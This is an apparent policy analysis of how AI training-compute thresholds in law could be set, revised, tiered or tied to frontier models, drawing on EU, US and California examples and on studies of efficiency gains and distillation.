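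Distilling a large model into a smaller one can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance by far more than a year of ordinary progress does. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of a small model's compute usually leave out the compute used to train the large one. Distillation spreads existing capabilities but doesn't by itself create more advanced ones, so a compute threshold can still cover the large model that first had a dangerous capability, even if it misses the smaller models distilled from it.

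Developers can also keep improving a model after training it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warn that this could make compute thresholds useless. If a company repeatedly added post-training to the same base model, using little compute each time, the model's capabilities could rise a long way while its total compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this at the time.

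GPT-5 is a partial example. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 took a fifth of that, GPT-5 took about 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold. Yet it performed about as well as the largest model known at the time. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

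### Two drifts that call for opposite corrections

Over two years, the central estimates of growth in the size of training runs would justify raising a threshold of 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27, while those of efficiency gains would justify lowering it to 10^24. These figures differ by a factor of 2,500, and even a regulator who can revise the threshold overnight has to choose between them.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can learn what is coming. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and, if growth continues, increasing it regularly. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models, and they would rely on other rules for capabilities that had become cheap to develop.

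*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, the compute threshold must come down if developers can train one with less compute than the threshold. It adds that lowering the threshold would eventually stop working, for example if someone could train such a model on a single consumer graphics card.

Erben and colleagues give two more reasons for raising a threshold. A regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and a capability may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less damage once companies have used similar models to find and fix the flaws in their own software. But a shortage of inspectors is a poor reason to call a model safe, and society adapts to some dangers more slowly than to others.

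The number of models covered also depends heavily on whether the threshold is raised or lowered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 27 models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028 and three will exceed 10^28. By the end of 2023, 19 notable models had already passed 10^24.

A law could use two thresholds instead of one. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiered requirements, which would let lawmakers raise the threshold for expensive duties, such as outside testing, while lowering the threshold for notifying the regulator. This would remove much of the conflict, but lawmakers would have two numbers to keep current, and developers just below the upper threshold would argue that the duties at the lower one were enough.

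### The case for a number that is hard to change

Before committing money to a model, a developer needs to know which rules will apply. According to Erben and colleagues, companies start planning the infrastructure for a large model 3 to 12 months before training, which takes 2 to 6 months. A threshold revised every six months could change three times between the first plans and the finished model.

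A regulator can avoid most of this by announcing changes early and applying them only to training that starts after a set date. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing the range in which the threshold is likely to move. A fixed threshold gives less certainty than it seems to, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more computing performance each year. At that rate, a developer whose budget covers a fifth of the threshold compute today would reach the threshold in about four years on the same budget.

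Lobbying is a stronger reason for caution. If an official can change a threshold with a signature, companies have an incentive to ask for a change every year, as the history of the computer export threshold suggests. Frequent revision would also give AI companies more influence through the information they hold. Erben and colleagues warn that developers might reveal or withhold facts about their models to move a threshold in their favour.

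But companies lobby legislatures too, as American car makers did over emission standards, and a rigid statute favours those with enough money and organisation to get it amended. A legislature can also change a number without giving reasons, while an agency has to publish its reasons and may have to defend them in court.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials who revise thresholds lack the democratic authority of legislators. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and voters can remove the legislators who make it. An official who moves a threshold tenfold may change which companies the law covers as much as a new statute would. For this reason, EU law forbids lawmakers to delegate the essential elements of a law.

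However, a statute can stop doing what legislators intended even if its text stays the same. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress imposed royalties on digital recording equipment. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the Act, still unchanged, did not cover a player that copied its music from a computer, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". A legislature that states its purpose and lets an agency update the figure may keep more control over the result than one that fixes the figure itself.

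Some supporters of numbers that are hard to revise fear that easy revision will mostly weaken rules, as happened with computer exports and as the NRC now proposes for ALARA. But EPA has tightened its limit on fine particles by rule, and the European Commission has lowered its conformity factors for diesel cars.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer that stays just below 10^26 FLOP could, after two years, build a model that would have taken 10^28 FLOP at the start. Lawmakers who fear political pressure could require stronger evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it. This would guard against careless increases but make it harder to exempt models that have proved harmless.

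### Designs for keeping a threshold current

Writers on regulation use the term "planned adaptation" when rulemakers decide in advance how they will revise a rule and gather the evidence to do so. One example is EPA's five-year reviews of its air standards, which involve a standing scientific committee. AI law so far has little planned adaptation beyond California's yearly recommendation.

Regulators may find it harder to get the evidence for a revision than to set a date for one. Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency in the largest models is prohibitively expensive, because it means training them with and without a given technique. They ask whether regulators could pay for a few targeted experiments of this kind. Without such experiments, a regulator who wants to correct for efficiency has to choose a value from a range of 2 to 50.

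A purpose clause defines what a threshold is supposed to achieve, to guide whoever updates it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest one that would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. This would stop an agency from extending a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots. But the "or" would let the agency pursue either of two aims that require opposite changes to the threshold, so the clause would not settle whether to raise or lower it. A clause with only one aim would be clearer, but it could also give opponents grounds to sue whenever the agency's estimate of efficiency looked doubtful, as most do.

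Scheduled reviews make it harder for a regulator to forget a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year, which would keep the drift small. In the EU, where a new threshold would take four to seven months to apply, the Commission could start its next review before the last change took effect. Developers might also time a training run to finish just before a review. As with EPA's air standards, a review may end with no change or not happen on time.

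Erben and colleagues lean towards combining reviews with continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to a sudden advance. Such a body would understand the technology better than a committee that meets twice a year, but it would need more staff than the Commission has so far given its model evaluation unit. Companies would also have less warning of changes.

A law could address inaction with an automatic default, multiplying its threshold by five every year unless the regulator published a different figure. The regulator would then have to explain any departure from the formula, and delay would no longer keep an old number in place. However, the formula could keep raising the threshold after growth in training compute had ended. If a threshold started at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and developers then stopped increasing their compute, it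 would exceed the compute used to train any existing model within a year and a half. A rising default would also make the efficiency problem worse, and companies that benefited from it would have a strong incentive to keep the regulator from acting.

Duties could instead expire by default unless someone renewed the threshold. That would create a deadline like the one that made Congress act on car emissions, but opponents could easily end the law by obstructing the renewal. California's SB 1047 would have kept the old number in force, which would have protected against a gap in the law but would not have fixed an outdated number.

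Definitions relative to the most advanced models adjust without a formula for growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes one that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time so that developers would know it in advance. The number of models covered is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35 a year. One company could also push its rivals' models below the threshold without those models becoming any safer. If it trained a model with 30 times as much compute as any rival's, a rival's next model would be covered only if it used at least three times as much compute as that rival had used before.

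Thresholds based on time have a similar weakness, because a dangerous model may stay in use long after newer ones have overtaken it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold in deciding which AI counts as frontier, but acknowledges problems with such thresholds and recommends that any law keep its definition of frontier AI open to change.

The most promising design uses compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler propose that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, and that the results should determine which precautions a developer must take. A mistake in the threshold would matter less, because a harmless model that crossed it would face some testing instead of the full set of duties. Lawmakers could therefore set the threshold fairly low and revise it less often.

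A low threshold still requires enough people to examine the models above it, and a capable model below it may never be tested. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose both false reports and very efficient training, but a regulator can do it only for models it knows about. The tests are also imperfect because, as Ho notes, developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. A pass mark set in law would be another numerical threshold, and models outgrow many benchmarks within a few years.
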